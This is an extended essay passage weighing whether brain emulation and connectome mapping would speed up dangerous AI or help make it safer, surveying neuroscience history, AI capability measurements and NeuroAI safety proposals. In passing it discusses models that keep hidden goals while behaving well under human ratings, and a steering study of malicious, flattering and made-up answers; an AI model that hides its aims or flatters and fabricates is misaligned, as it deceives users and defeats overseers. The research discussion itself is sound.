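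These are real advantages, but checking a mouse may be harder than the reader suggests, because a mouse that runs a maze correctly on Monday might develop a strange memory problem by Friday.

The post's writer replied that the danger would come from someone else taking the emulation, enlarging its cortex many times over and training it as an AI, not from the mouse itself. If a mouse cortex did not scale well, a monkey's or a chimpanzee's might. The first reader answered that a superintelligence developed from a chimpanzee would probably treat people better than one developed from a language model. That may be true if its makers kept the chimpanzee's social drives, but a company that wanted only the learning ability could leave them out.

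The reader also doubted that AI companies would need any of this, since they are already making rapid progress and a few fragments of brain would hardly matter. The writer thought this objection undercut the case for emulation. People want an emulated human to help control AI because they expect it to do something AI cannot, such as improve its own intelligence safely. If they are right, the project must at some point put that ability into a computer, and AI developers could then take it.

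This reply works against anyone who values emulations for their intelligence, but less well against someone who values them for their motives. An emulated person might be no more capable than existing AI but still worth having because people could trust her to check its work. Her builders would then have less of value to leak, and also less reason to build her, since they could hire a trustworthy living person to do the same job.

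Several readers thought that copies would teach AI developers little. Engineers can already inspect every number inside a language model and still cannot say how it thinks, so a complete copy of a brain might be just as hard to understand. Jonas and Kording's results also suggest this. Another commenter added that a snapshot of a cortex would mostly contain what an animal knows, but developers want to know how the animal works out something new. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge.

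The same commenter thought that people worry too much about running a copy without understanding it, because simulating every part is far slower than reproducing the logic, as with Byrnes's old game consoles. Even the fastest modern computer cannot simulate the individual transistors of *Pong*, a 1972 video game, fast enough to play it in real time.

If that is right, raw brain data is fairly safe until somebody works out the logic, and the commenter thinks some kinds of mapping are worth doing for AI safety. The post's writer is less sure, because people can train a system they do not understand. An AI company might find that adding a patch of simulated cortex improved its models and never learn why. Whether that could happen depends on how well brain tissue and artificial networks work together, which nobody has tested at a large enough scale to find out.

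### Which will come first

Most forecasts put human emulation well after other forms of AGI. Schons expects convincing models of flies or fish larvae within years. If those succeed, he expects a mouse in the 2030s and a first human emulation by the late 2040s, but he says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives 2064 as Sandberg's median date for the technology. The 2026 memo notes that the early human models Schons has in mind would probably not be able to learn and would not reproduce a particular person, so an emulation that could do a job for a year would take longer still. The memo forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

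Much of the older case for emulation assumed that emulations would arrive before other advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, he thought emulation would probably reduce the risk when machine intelligence first arrived. The later arrival of more capable AI might be less abrupt because the emulations would already be numerous and fast. They might also find it easier to control a new AI closer to their own level. He was unsure whether these benefits outweighed the danger of going through two transitions.

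If AGI arrives first, nearly all of those benefits disappear, but the fragments could still do harm before then. Warning from emulated animals would not help much either. A regulator who waited for a convincing mouse emulation before writing rules might still be waiting when somebody used a learning method from mouse cortex in an AI. Rules for emulations would not cover that AI, because it would not be an emulation.

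### Could AI end the slow pace?

*From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes how AI has already sped up brain mapping. It reports that one team completed eight worm connectomes in two years, working about forty times as fast as the team that made the first. Programs now also find synapses and sort cells into types. But human brain mapping has only just begun, and the largest samples are about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain.

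Jain and Lichtman expect AI to help even more with interpretation. They think evolution has left brains too full of accidents and odd fixes for people to reduce to a simple explanation by hand. They propose counting a circuit as understood if scientists can simulate its activity, predict what will happen when part of it fails, and generate artificial wiring diagrams that nobody can tell from real ones. A program could pass all three tests without anyone being able to explain how.

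By this standard, the microchip study is much less reassuring. Jonas and Kording's methods failed to produce an explanation a person could read, but an AI trained on the same recordings might still predict the chip's behaviour well. A program that met the three tests for a piece of cortex would also be a partial emulation. Jain and Lichtman hope that brain wiring will inspire more powerful AI, including systems that are good at planning or language because they imitate the brain regions responsible. They also warn that such technology could be misused, and call for open discussion among scientists, ethicists, policymakers and the public.

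AI cannot speed up every step equally. Schons doubts that speeding up some steps will do much for the whole process, which has dozens of interdependent steps, many limited by chemistry. The 2026 memo estimates how quickly a superintelligent AI could produce a human emulation if it started today. Tracing neurons would take almost no time. But laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can study how they change, and the AI would probably need several batches, which would take three to 12 months. Testing the method on a mouse would add two to four months, and scanning the human brain another two to four. Since each step depends on the one before, the total is seven to 20 months, and any serious mistake would add more.

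Decades could therefore shrink to a year or two, leaving legislators very little time. The memo's writer does not expect this to matter much, because an AI able to do the work would already be better than an emulation at almost everything. A human emulation that could learn would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and would run at about five times human speed at most. Small errors in emulating the slow changes in neurons might also produce someone who was, in effect, drunk or insane.

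The memo finds one situation in which earlier research might help. Governments might agree to stop developing AI, use what they already have to make emulations, and need to finish before the agreement collapsed. Suppose that emulations take T months to make, that earlier research saves Δ months, and that the agreement has a constant chance h of collapsing in any month. The saving matters only if the collapse falls in those last Δ months, and the chance of that is approximately

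hΔe^(−hT)

This chance is largest when h = 1/T. The memo takes T as 12 months and guesses that spending $100 million now would save 0.3 months, which gives a chance of at most 0.9%. It puts the chance of being in such a situation at 1%. These numbers are guesses, and a 30-year agreement would leave plenty of time for emulation without early spending. On the post's view, emulation research during such a pause could also undermine the pause by uncovering learning methods that people could use to build AGI.

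AI helps most with work done on computers, such as tracing cells, fitting models and searching for the rules by which synapses change. Finishing a human emulation also requires people to grow, stain and scan tissue. Better AI is therefore likely to speed up work on the fragments more than work on the whole mind, so the period that worries the post's writer would start sooner. By then, though, AI developers might have much less use for what they could learn from the fragments.

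## How much AI still needs neuroscience

AI developers may be able to make progress without studying the brain at all, in which case premise 4 fails even if the other three hold. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have debated this for years, mostly by arguing over how much AI researchers have learned from the brain in the past.

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a kind of switch that turns on if the sum of its inputs is large enough. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), this laid the groundwork for many of the networks behind the most powerful AI systems, yet the historian Matthew Cobb calls the original framework "complete rubbish". Both can be true, because engineers did not need an accurate account of the neuron to take from neuroscience the idea of joining many simple units and storing knowledge in the strengths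 of their connections.

### Convolutional networks

In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex of cats that each responded to light in one small part of the animal's view. Kunihiko Fukushima drew on their work in 1980 to design the neocognitron, a network with layers of small feature detectors. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the first practical network of this type, called a convolutional network, to read handwritten digits. Convolutional networks later dominated computer vision.

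They owe much of their success to using the same detector everywhere in a picture. Suppose a picture has 10,000 positions and a detector examines a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, with one adjustable weight for each pixel:

a separate detector at each position: 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 weights

one shared detector: 25 weights

Because the network has so few weights to set, it needs far fewer examples, and once it can detect an edge in one corner, it can detect the same edge anywhere.

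The visual cortex does not work this way, as Samuel Gershman (2024) points out in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* Hubel and Wiesel's cells differed in the shape and size of the patch they responded to, with sizes ranging from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field. Some responded to only one eye and others to both. In a 1974 paper that Fukushima did not cite, Hubel and Wiesel showed that the patches also get larger away from the centre of gaze. So one of the features that made these networks practical contradicted the biology. Fukushima got the general layout from the brain, though, and nobody knows how long engineers would have taken to think of it themselves.

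### Reward prediction and dopamine

The child with the biscuit tin learned by comparing the reward she expected with the one she got. Temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton published in 1988 after years of work with Andrew Barto, extends this to events that only lead to a reward later:

new V(now) = V(now) + a[r + V(next) − V(now)]

Suppose she hears footsteps in the hall before someone takes down the tin. No biscuit comes with the footsteps, so r is 0, but the tin comes next, and she already values it at 0.875. If a is ½, the value of the footsteps rises from 0 to about 0.44. After enough repetitions, even the earliest events in the chain gain value. Programs that learn from rewards still rely heavily on this method.

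Sutton and Barto knew a lot of psychology and wanted both to explain how animals learn and to build machines that learn. Gershman compares a paper they wrote on animal conditioning in 1981 with a chapter from 1990. Both use largely the same experiments, but only the chapter uses temporal difference learning. If the animal data had been enough to suggest the method, he argues, they would have found it by 1981. They found it by working out what problem a learning machine has to solve. In the mid-1990s, neuroscientists noticed that some dopamine cells behaved like the error in the square brackets. The method therefore came from AI, with some early help from psychology, before neuroscience linked it to the brain.

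Brain research could speed up AI without supplying new ideas. If engineers propose a method and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, Gershman considers that a pretty good clue that the engineers are on the right track, at least for humanlike intelligence. That clue could save years for a company choosing among ten half-tested methods. A history that covers only the inventions AI borrowed from neuroscience would leave out this contribution.

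### The transformer

Language models use a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Until then, many people expected recurrent networks to handle speech and text. These networks process one word at a time and feed their activity back into themselves, much as brain circuits do. They were hard to train on long passages because the error signal has to travel back through every step. A signal that shrinks by 10% at each step falls to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps, while one that grows by 10% reaches nearly 14,000 times its original size.

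A transformer takes in the whole passage at once. For each word, it computes a list of numbers called a query, which represents what would help to interpret that word, and another called a key, which represents what the word can contribute to others. It then scores every pair of words:

score(i, j) = query of word i · key of word j

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The higher the score, the more information the network passes from word j to word i. In "The dog that bit the postman was ill", a trained model should connect "ill" strongly to "dog". A passage of 1,000 words has a million such pairs, but graphics chips can work on huge numbers of them at once.

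In *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published in The Transmitter, Dean Buonomano, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, stresses how little this design resembles a brain. The scoring requires multiplying two sets of activity together, which would be awkward to do with neurons. The network also has no sense of time. It can use the order of words only because each one carries a label for its position, and a chatbot can't wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program.

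Buonomano still credits neuroscience with several AI techniques, including dropout, which switches off random units during training, and learning from rewards. He compares dropout to the way synapses sometimes fail. The comparison is fair, but dropout's inventors said that a theory about sexual reproduction had motivated them. Lists like this can easily include techniques that resemble something in the brain but did not come from neuroscience.

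### How researchers read this history

Hassabis and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the brain is the only existing proof that general intelligence is possible, and that studying it would be a rich source of new algorithms. Demis Hassabis had co-founded DeepMind on the principle that building intelligence and understanding the brain were one project. In 2023, Anthony Zador and colleagues went further, calling neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI and asking for investment in fundamental research to speed that progress. Since 2017, however, progress in AI has come mainly from scaling up the transformer, which was introduced that year, and finding better ways to train it.

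Gershman thinks the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience. He doubts that anyone can find the principle behind brain recordings just by looking at them. Information theory, for example, came from engineering and gave neuroscientists a way to interpret their measurements. On this view, the theory that explains brain data will probably come from outside neuroscience.

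Ankit Patel worked on MICrONS, a project to map a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which the US government funded partly to improve machine learning. In *Neuroscience → AI*, his slides for a US National Academies workshop, Patel (2023) asked why the project had not had a bigger impact on AI. He answered that engineers can build intelligence without understanding it deeply, and mostly need more data and computing power. He distinguished ideas, which are cheap to try in software, from costly experiments. He thought a few large projects might still help AI, such as training networks to predict the responses of whole brain areas.

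Patel had also sat on grant panels and seen "jaw-dropping claims" about what neuroscience would do for AI, so anyone who judges a project's danger from its grant proposal may overestimate that danger. But Patel had his own interests, including a company that audits AI systems, and he recommended auditing as a better use of neuroscientists' skills.

He supports his case with Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton observed that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods which can use more computing power keep beating them. But this lesson doesn't count against copying a general learning method from the cortex, as Byrnes expects people to do, because Sutton recommends general learning methods. The lesson applies better to projects that would copy the details of particular circuits.

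Even Buonomano is less certain than his title suggests. In an interview, *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025), he conceded that AI might need neuroscience to reach "the next level". He mainly objected to the idea that AI couldn't advance without neuroscience.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

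The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours could have a true horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

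Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Claude has since helped to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nobody needed a theory of the brain to build Claude. Proving a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for over 160 years is also hard to describe as merely applying existing knowledge.

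Proofs are unusually convenient to train on, however, because a computer can check whether they are correct. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This kind of judgement matters a great deal in AI research, because somebody has to decide which idea is worth a month of work before anyone can check whether it was.

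Figures from inside the companies are mixed too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues from such data that real work is much messier than METR's tasks and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. At Anthropic, METR concluded that AI development now moves roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the company redacted the most important evidence, so few outsiders can check the conclusion.

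### Will language models level off?

Byrnes expects that something other than language models will reach superintelligence. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he described this as a belief that language models would plateau, but he later apologised for the word. He compares language models to a chess engine taking a test in which half the questions are chess puzzles and half are sports trivia. However good the engine got at chess, it would never score much above 50%. So he can accept steady, even spectacular, progress on what language models do well.

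Progress has been uneven. Before a company trains a model to follow instructions or reason, it trains it to predict text, and measures the result as perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. OpenAI has published its figures, and Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but improved hugely by GPT-6.2. During the flat period, the models kept getting more capable through other kinds of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it used little test data. Even so, the flat period did not mean that language models had reached their limit.

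None of this refutes Byrnes, because he predicts a limit on the kinds of things language models can do. But it does show that his prediction is hard to test, since every new success can be classed with chess until a model does something he said it could not, such as founding a company and running it for years without help. The Riemann proof should still count as some evidence against him. He attributes human inventions such as quantum mechanics to the brain's general learning method, and a language model has now made a discovery of comparable difficulty without that method.

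*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers how new the missing method would have to be. It lists the steps that led to current models, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and models that reason at length in 2024, and treats them as branches of an evolutionary tree. AGI might branch off at the transformer, or it might share little with language models beyond being a neural network. The post argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one.

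How much neuroscience matters also depends on where AGI branches off. If AGI needs only one more step like the last few, AI companies will probably find it themselves, as they found the others. If it branches off much earlier, as Byrnes expects, fewer of their methods carry over and the brain becomes a more valuable example to copy. The companies' AI agents might still find the method first by trying a great many ideas, though METR's results suggest the agents are weakest at choosing which ideas to pursue.

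### Learning and energy

Brains learn from much less experience than current AI and run on much less power. By the age of about 12, a child has heard or read roughly 100 million words. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, roughly 150,000 times as many. This comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, since she has also spent years looking at and touching things, and the model learned law, chemistry and many languages. But nobody has yet trained a leading model on as little text as a child gets.

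The child also keeps learning, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Buonomano explains that a transformer makes up for its lack of working memory by adding its own output to the text and reading everything again, like an employee who rereads a thick notebook before every task but never gets better at the job. This method works surprisingly well, as the 27-hour tasks show. It may work less well for a job that depends on years of experience with particular customers and colleagues, and Byrnes doubts that training a model to imitate people can ever produce real continual learning. Flourish plans to address this gap with a model that learns while people use it.

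Biology may have the most left to offer AI in reducing power use. A brain uses about 20 watts, while one Nvidia H100 chip uses up to 700. Gershman cites chips that imitate the brain's irregular pulses and use dramatically less energy than ordinary ones, though most AI developers still find other methods more convenient. Buonomano says energy use is one reason the field is looking at recurrent networks again, but many of the new designs use operations that neurons cannot easily perform. Ordinary engineering is also reducing the computing power AI needs. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks more efficient use of computing power is a very large part of the recent acceleration.

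AI does not have to be energy-efficient to be dangerous. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a 700-watt chip costs 7 cents an hour. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, so companies will evidently pay a lot for useful work. Efficiency has more effect on who can run such systems, because a powerful AI that needed only 20 watts could run on a laptop, where regulators would not notice it.

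### If AI arrives first, or stops

If language models or similar systems become superhuman within a few years, today's brain research will have had almost no time to add to the danger from AI. Hubel and Wiesel's research on vision in cats took 30 years to lead to LeCun's network for recognizing handwritten digits. Drugs and brain implants could still harm people, but those risks do not depend on who builds AGI. Already published neuroscience findings could still matter, as Byrnes expects, but stopping new experiments would not make those findings unavailable.

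If progress with current AI methods stalls, more people will look for another method, and investors who now fund larger data centres might pay for brain research instead. This matters even if a stall is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a stall is 10%, and that a particular discovery about the cortex would then raise the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The discovery's expected contribution is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 percentage points, which is a lot for one discovery. If the chance of a stall is 1%, the contribution falls to 0.02 percentage points.

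A legal halt to AI would create the same opening, though its strongest advocates seldom mention this. Governments could most easily restrict enormous training runs, because the data centres are visible, but a brain-like system would fall below such a limit if Byrnes is right about how little hardware it needs. Companies working on such systems could also present them as the safe alternative, as Astera already does. A long pause would give neuroscience the decades it has usually needed to influence AI. A law meant to last that long would therefore have to cover brain-like systems too, by limiting what an AI can do instead of how much computing power went into it.

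## How brain research could make AI safer

Some brain research might reduce the danger from AI. People who want to prioritise that research rely on Nick Bostrom's idea of differential technology development, which means speeding up technologies that lower risk relative to those that raise it. Because the order in which discoveries arrive is what matters, a project can be worth doing even if it brings a dangerous discovery slightly closer, as long as it brings a protective one much closer.

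Suppose neuroscientists would work out how the cortex learns in 2045 and how the brain produces compassion in 2050 (both dates are invented). For five years, people could build a capable learner without knowing how to make it care about anyone. A project that brought the first discovery forward by one year and the second by eight would reverse the order, with compassion understood in 2042 and the cortex in 2044, but people would have one year less to prepare. Nobody can estimate such dates well, and Byrnes hopes only to do better than chance.

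### Which part of the brain to understand first

In 2023, Byrnes applied this idea to connectomics. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem produce people's innate drives, and he wants neuroscientists to understand them as long as possible before they understand the cortex. He says the field is doing the opposite, with almost all the best researchers who have a talent for algorithms studying the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They look at the hypothalamus and brainstem only where these connect directly to the learning circuits. Byrnes wants to know why the brain produces a reward, while they study how the reward changes what an animal has learned.

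A wiring map would tell us more about the brain's innate drives than about how the cortex learns. The connections in an adult mouse's cortex mostly record what that mouse has learned. Like the weights of a trained artificial network, they give only indirect evidence of the learning method. Neuroscientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so Byrnes expects a larger map to add little. He thinks the wiring in the hypothalamus and brainstem is mostly innate, and that a map of it would show some of the circuits that produce the drives.

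Byrnes estimates that these regions contain a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness. A handful of laboratories specialise in these regions, and he thinks they carefully characterise about ten groups a year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Many more researchers study hunger circuits, because they want to understand obesity.

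However, a connectome doesn't by itself show which circuit produces compassion. It would also miss much of what happens in the hypothalamus, where the neurons that control milk flow coordinate partly by releasing chemicals. Byrnes accepts these limits and wants the map to help researchers choose which groups to study in the laboratory. He would like it to include those chemicals and their receptors. He would also prefer a human map, because he suspects that human social drives may differ even from a chimpanzee's. If they do, the animal maps that researchers can make soonest may lack the circuits he most wants to find.

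### Five brains for $150 million

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne, asks the US Congress to fund a project of this kind. It proposes spending $30 million a year for five years to map five whole brains: a male mouse's, a female mouse's, a prairie vole's, a tree shrew's and a naked mole-rat's. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which sets up non-profit research organisations with a fixed lifespan, and Payne runs one of them, E11 Bio.

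They chose the animals for their contrasting social lives. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies. Researchers could look for reward circuits that all the animals share and for differences that might explain their behaviour. But the project would map only one brain for each species other than the mouse. Since even two similar roundworms can be wired quite differently, researchers would need further experiments to tell whether a difference was typical of the species or peculiar to one animal.

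AI developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne fear that this changes a model's outward behavior but not its hidden goals, much as a sociopath can learn to act kindly. Mammals have several reward circuits that sometimes compete and help restrain impulses. Mapping those circuits might help researchers design better reward functions for AI, though they would still have to work out what the circuits compute.

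About $50 million of the budget would buy equipment, and $100 million would cover running costs. The team would release a pilot map of ten cubic millimetres in the first year, a complete male mouse brain by the end of the second, and three more species in the fourth. The budget averages $30 million per brain. Schons, who is also optimistic about the new methods, expects the first mouse connectome to cost at least $100 million and take about five years. Payne's organisation develops the kind of technology the project would use, so he knows it well but also has an interest in its success.

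The US government has shown interest but has not promised any money. The National Science Foundation has begun to fund independent research teams called X-Labs. The White House report *Science* (Kratsios, 2026; unrelated to the journal) suggests that a hypothetical X-Lab could map the reward and motivation circuits of several small mammals. It says the maps could help with depression, addiction and autism, and give AI developers a model for more robust systems. Its list of budget priorities for 2028 includes neuroscience but doesn't mention connectomics.

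Some neuroscientists worried about what such a project would displace. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*, Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah feared that large programmes would crowd out curiosity-driven research. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard pointed out that connectomics began in universities, with no prospect of profit. None of the scientists quoted mentioned that AI developers might misuse the maps.

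### Imitating how brains represent the world

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses seven proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer. Five would imitate how brains represent or process information, for example by modelling the senses or training AI on brain recordings. One would copy the brain's drives, and one would use neuroscientists' methods to inspect artificial networks. The team preferred proposals that would improve safety without greatly increasing AI's capabilities.

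Imitating the brain might make AI harder to fool. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* shows a photograph of a chihuahua that a program correctly identifies. After someone adds noise too faint for a person to see, the program classifies the dog as a microwave with high confidence. People don't make this mistake, so a network that represented pictures the way a brain does might not make it either.

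Mineault and colleagues tested the idea with an artificial network standing in for the brain. They trained this "teacher" on simplified digits, including some altered to trick it, until it was hard to fool. They then trained "student" networks on unaltered digits. Some students learned only to give the teacher's answers. Others also had to match its internal activity, so that two digits that produced similar activity in the teacher also did so in the student.

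The team then attacked the students with altered digits. With the smallest training set, students that had learned only the answers got 45% right, and those that had also matched the teacher's activity got 62%. But students trained directly on altered digits, the standard defence, got 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one percentage point.

The activity therefore carried some of the teacher's resistance, even though the students never saw an altered digit in training. In a second experiment, with small photographs, the benefit shrank and eventually vanished as the team added noise to the teacher's activity, and real brain recordings are noisy. Still, some earlier experiments with real neurons had found gains. In one, researchers made a network's internal activity more like that of about 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, and its accuracy on noisy pictures rose by 22.5%. But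 most experiments of this kind compared the result with an unprotected network rather than one with the standard defence.

### Copying drives

Researchers can study a simple drive in songbirds. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song and practises until its own song matches, without being given food for singing well. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues played a distorting sound over one syllable about half the times a bird sang it, so that the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. Some of its dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one. The bird's brain was evidently producing its own reward by comparing what it heard with what it expected.

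Mineault and colleagues suggest that people might learn cultural or aesthetic values from others in a similar way. The experiment shows how a learned standard can guide an animal's further learning, but not why the bird wants to match the adult's song at all. Byrnes most wants an answer to the equivalent question about people.

Researchers might be able to calculate rewards from dopamine signals. In temporal difference learning, the error is r + V(next) − V(now), so

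r = error + V(now) − V(next)

Suppose a child values the biscuit tin at 0.875, expects nothing after the biscuit, and has an error of 0.125 when she tastes it. The reward is then 0.125 + 0.875 − 0 = 1. In a real brain, dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals, and a reward's value depends on the animal's condition. Water, for example, is very rewarding to a thirsty mouse but not to one that has just drunk all it wants.

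Another approach is to train artificial networks for different goals and see which network's activity best matches the brain's. So far, this has not distinguished the goals well. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of English speakers listening to podcasts. When networks with such different goals fit equally well, we can't tell from the match which goal, if either, the brain has. This is one reason to trace the circuits themselves.

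A complete account of human drives would include some that nobody should put into a machine, since people fight wars, favour their own group and enjoy revenge. Mineault and colleagues would therefore copy only selected features of the brain, and Byrnes would edit the drives before giving them to an AI. Leaving out the harmful drives may be difficult if the same circuit supports both kindness and aggression. Male prairie voles, for example, start to attack strangers after they bond with a mate. In 1993, James Winslow, Thomas Insel and colleagues found that blocking the hormone vasopressin before mating prevented both the bond and the attacks.

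Byrnes argues that because some people are kind, a sufficiently humanlike machine could be kind too. This shows that a good design is possible, but not how many bad designs would look similar. Flawed human drives might still be safer than none, because he expects a brain-like AGI without social instincts to be ruthless.

### Using neuroscience to inspect AI

AI researchers can also borrow neuroscientists' methods without copying anything from the brain. Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied a network that had learned to recognise images and found units that seemed to respond to curves. They showed the network curves at many angles and measured the units' responses, much as Hubel and Wiesel had tested cells in a cat's visual cortex. Each unit responded most strongly to curves at a particular angle. The researchers then built a replacement circuit by setting its connections by hand, and it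 behaved much like the learned one.

This is stronger evidence of understanding than Jonas and Kording got from their microchip, because the team could rebuild what it had described. But detecting curves is a small part of recognising images, and most units in a language model respond to many unrelated things. AI researchers have therefore begun studying patterns of activity across many units, as neuroscientists did before them. Anthropic found a pattern in one version of Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When the pattern was strengthened, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge.

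In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues used a similar method on more worrying traits. They recorded a language model's activity when it gave malicious, flattering or made-up answers, and subtracted its activity when it didn't. The difference gave them a direction for each trait, and pushing the model's activity the opposite way weakened that trait. Pushing towards the trait while training the model on bad data made the model less likely to acquire it permanently. The researchers used two fairly small models, and the method might work less well on larger ones or on a model that had learned to hide its aims.

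Research of this kind requires no new discoveries about the brain, so it avoids most of the dangers that critics of neuroscience describe, but it also gives little reason to fund more neuroscience. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may already have adopted many of the field's useful insights, though they think others are still worth borrowing. They also expect neuroscientists to benefit from methods AI researchers have developed for studying artificial networks.

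### Emulated people as alignment researchers

A more ambitious hope is that emulated people could solve the alignment problem. Copies of a few trusted researchers could work faster than living researchers and in much greater numbers. An emulated person could also serve as the AGI. She would already be generally intelligent, and nobody would have to write a reward function for her.

Based on figures in the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, a hundred emulated researchers could do at most 500 years of research in a year, but they would need between 1 and 4 million H100 chips. Their employer would have to believe they were worth more than the AI agents it could run on the same chips.

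Byrnes would like brain emulation to come before brain-like AGI but thinks it probably won't, because anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build brain-like AGI sooner. Mapping a human connectome in advance would shorten the delay between the two. If researchers then worked out the brain's algorithms, emulation might arrive almost as soon as brain-like AGI. With very good secrecy and some luck, its makers might have a few years in which emulations existed but other brain-like AGI did not.

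The gap could also stay wide. An AGI developer can replace a poorly understood part of the brain with something artificial, but an emulation has to reproduce that part. The best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip may also be very different from how neurons run them. That would not matter for a new mind, but the makers of an emulation would have to translate a person's memories into the new form, and some might be lost.

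One reader of Byrnes's 2023 post suggested that an aligned AI could study a brain emulation to learn what people value, even if the emulation ran too slowly to do research. The AI would already have to want to act on what it learned, so this would solve only part of the problem.

Early emulations might stay faithful for only half a minute. A reader of the 2026 post against emulation research suggested linking many such copies so that each handled a small part of a question. The post's writer asked whether any arrangement of these copies could save the world within five years, and how it would improve on existing AI. Nobody gave a quantitative answer. Work is also hard to divide into half-minute pieces when a researcher needs weeks to see why an idea fails.

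Another difficulty is whether a copy could be trusted. Mineault and colleagues point out that even choosing someone like Gandhi as the template would raise hard questions about identity and values. They add that identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy might not keep behaving as the original would have.

### The 2026 dispute over connectomics

Byrnes, commenting on the 2026 post against emulation research, mostly agreed with it but made an exception for connectomics. He thought most projects calling themselves emulation research would do more harm than good. But he wanted to judge each project by what it would teach people, rather than by whether it might lead to a partial emulation. The post's writer said the argument was not mainly about projects limited to connectomics, and was unsure whether those would help AI developers.

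Opinions differed on the risk of publishing a brain map. Marblestone and Payne would make their map freely available in a form that any AI laboratory could search. The writer thought that publishing a mouse connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. Byrnes answered that the useful facts about the cortex are mostly public already, because small studies can measure almost everything about a patch of cortex that a whole-brain project would measure.

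Byrnes's answer is convincing if the cortex uses much the same method everywhere. But if its regions learn in significantly different ways, a map of the whole cortex could reveal more than a map of one patch. A project could limit this risk by mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem, but it would miss many of the connections that, in his account, allow a thought alone to trigger a drive.

The writer also distrusted the reasoning behind such projects, which accepts a small speed-up in AI in return for a large gain in safety. Many researchers had made this trade, and the writer thought the results had been bad. Funders could not tell in advance which projects would help and which would do harm. The writer compared this to shopping at a used-car lot that probably has a good car, when no buyer can tell which one it is.

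Byrnes called this an overreaction. He agreed that people often mistakenly publish something because alignment requires it, without noticing that building AGI requires it too. Somebody would have found it before AGI arrived anyway, so publishing early only saves AI developers time. He thinks work on reward functions is different. Developers can build a powerful AI without knowing how to make it kind, so they won't necessarily learn how on the way to AGI.

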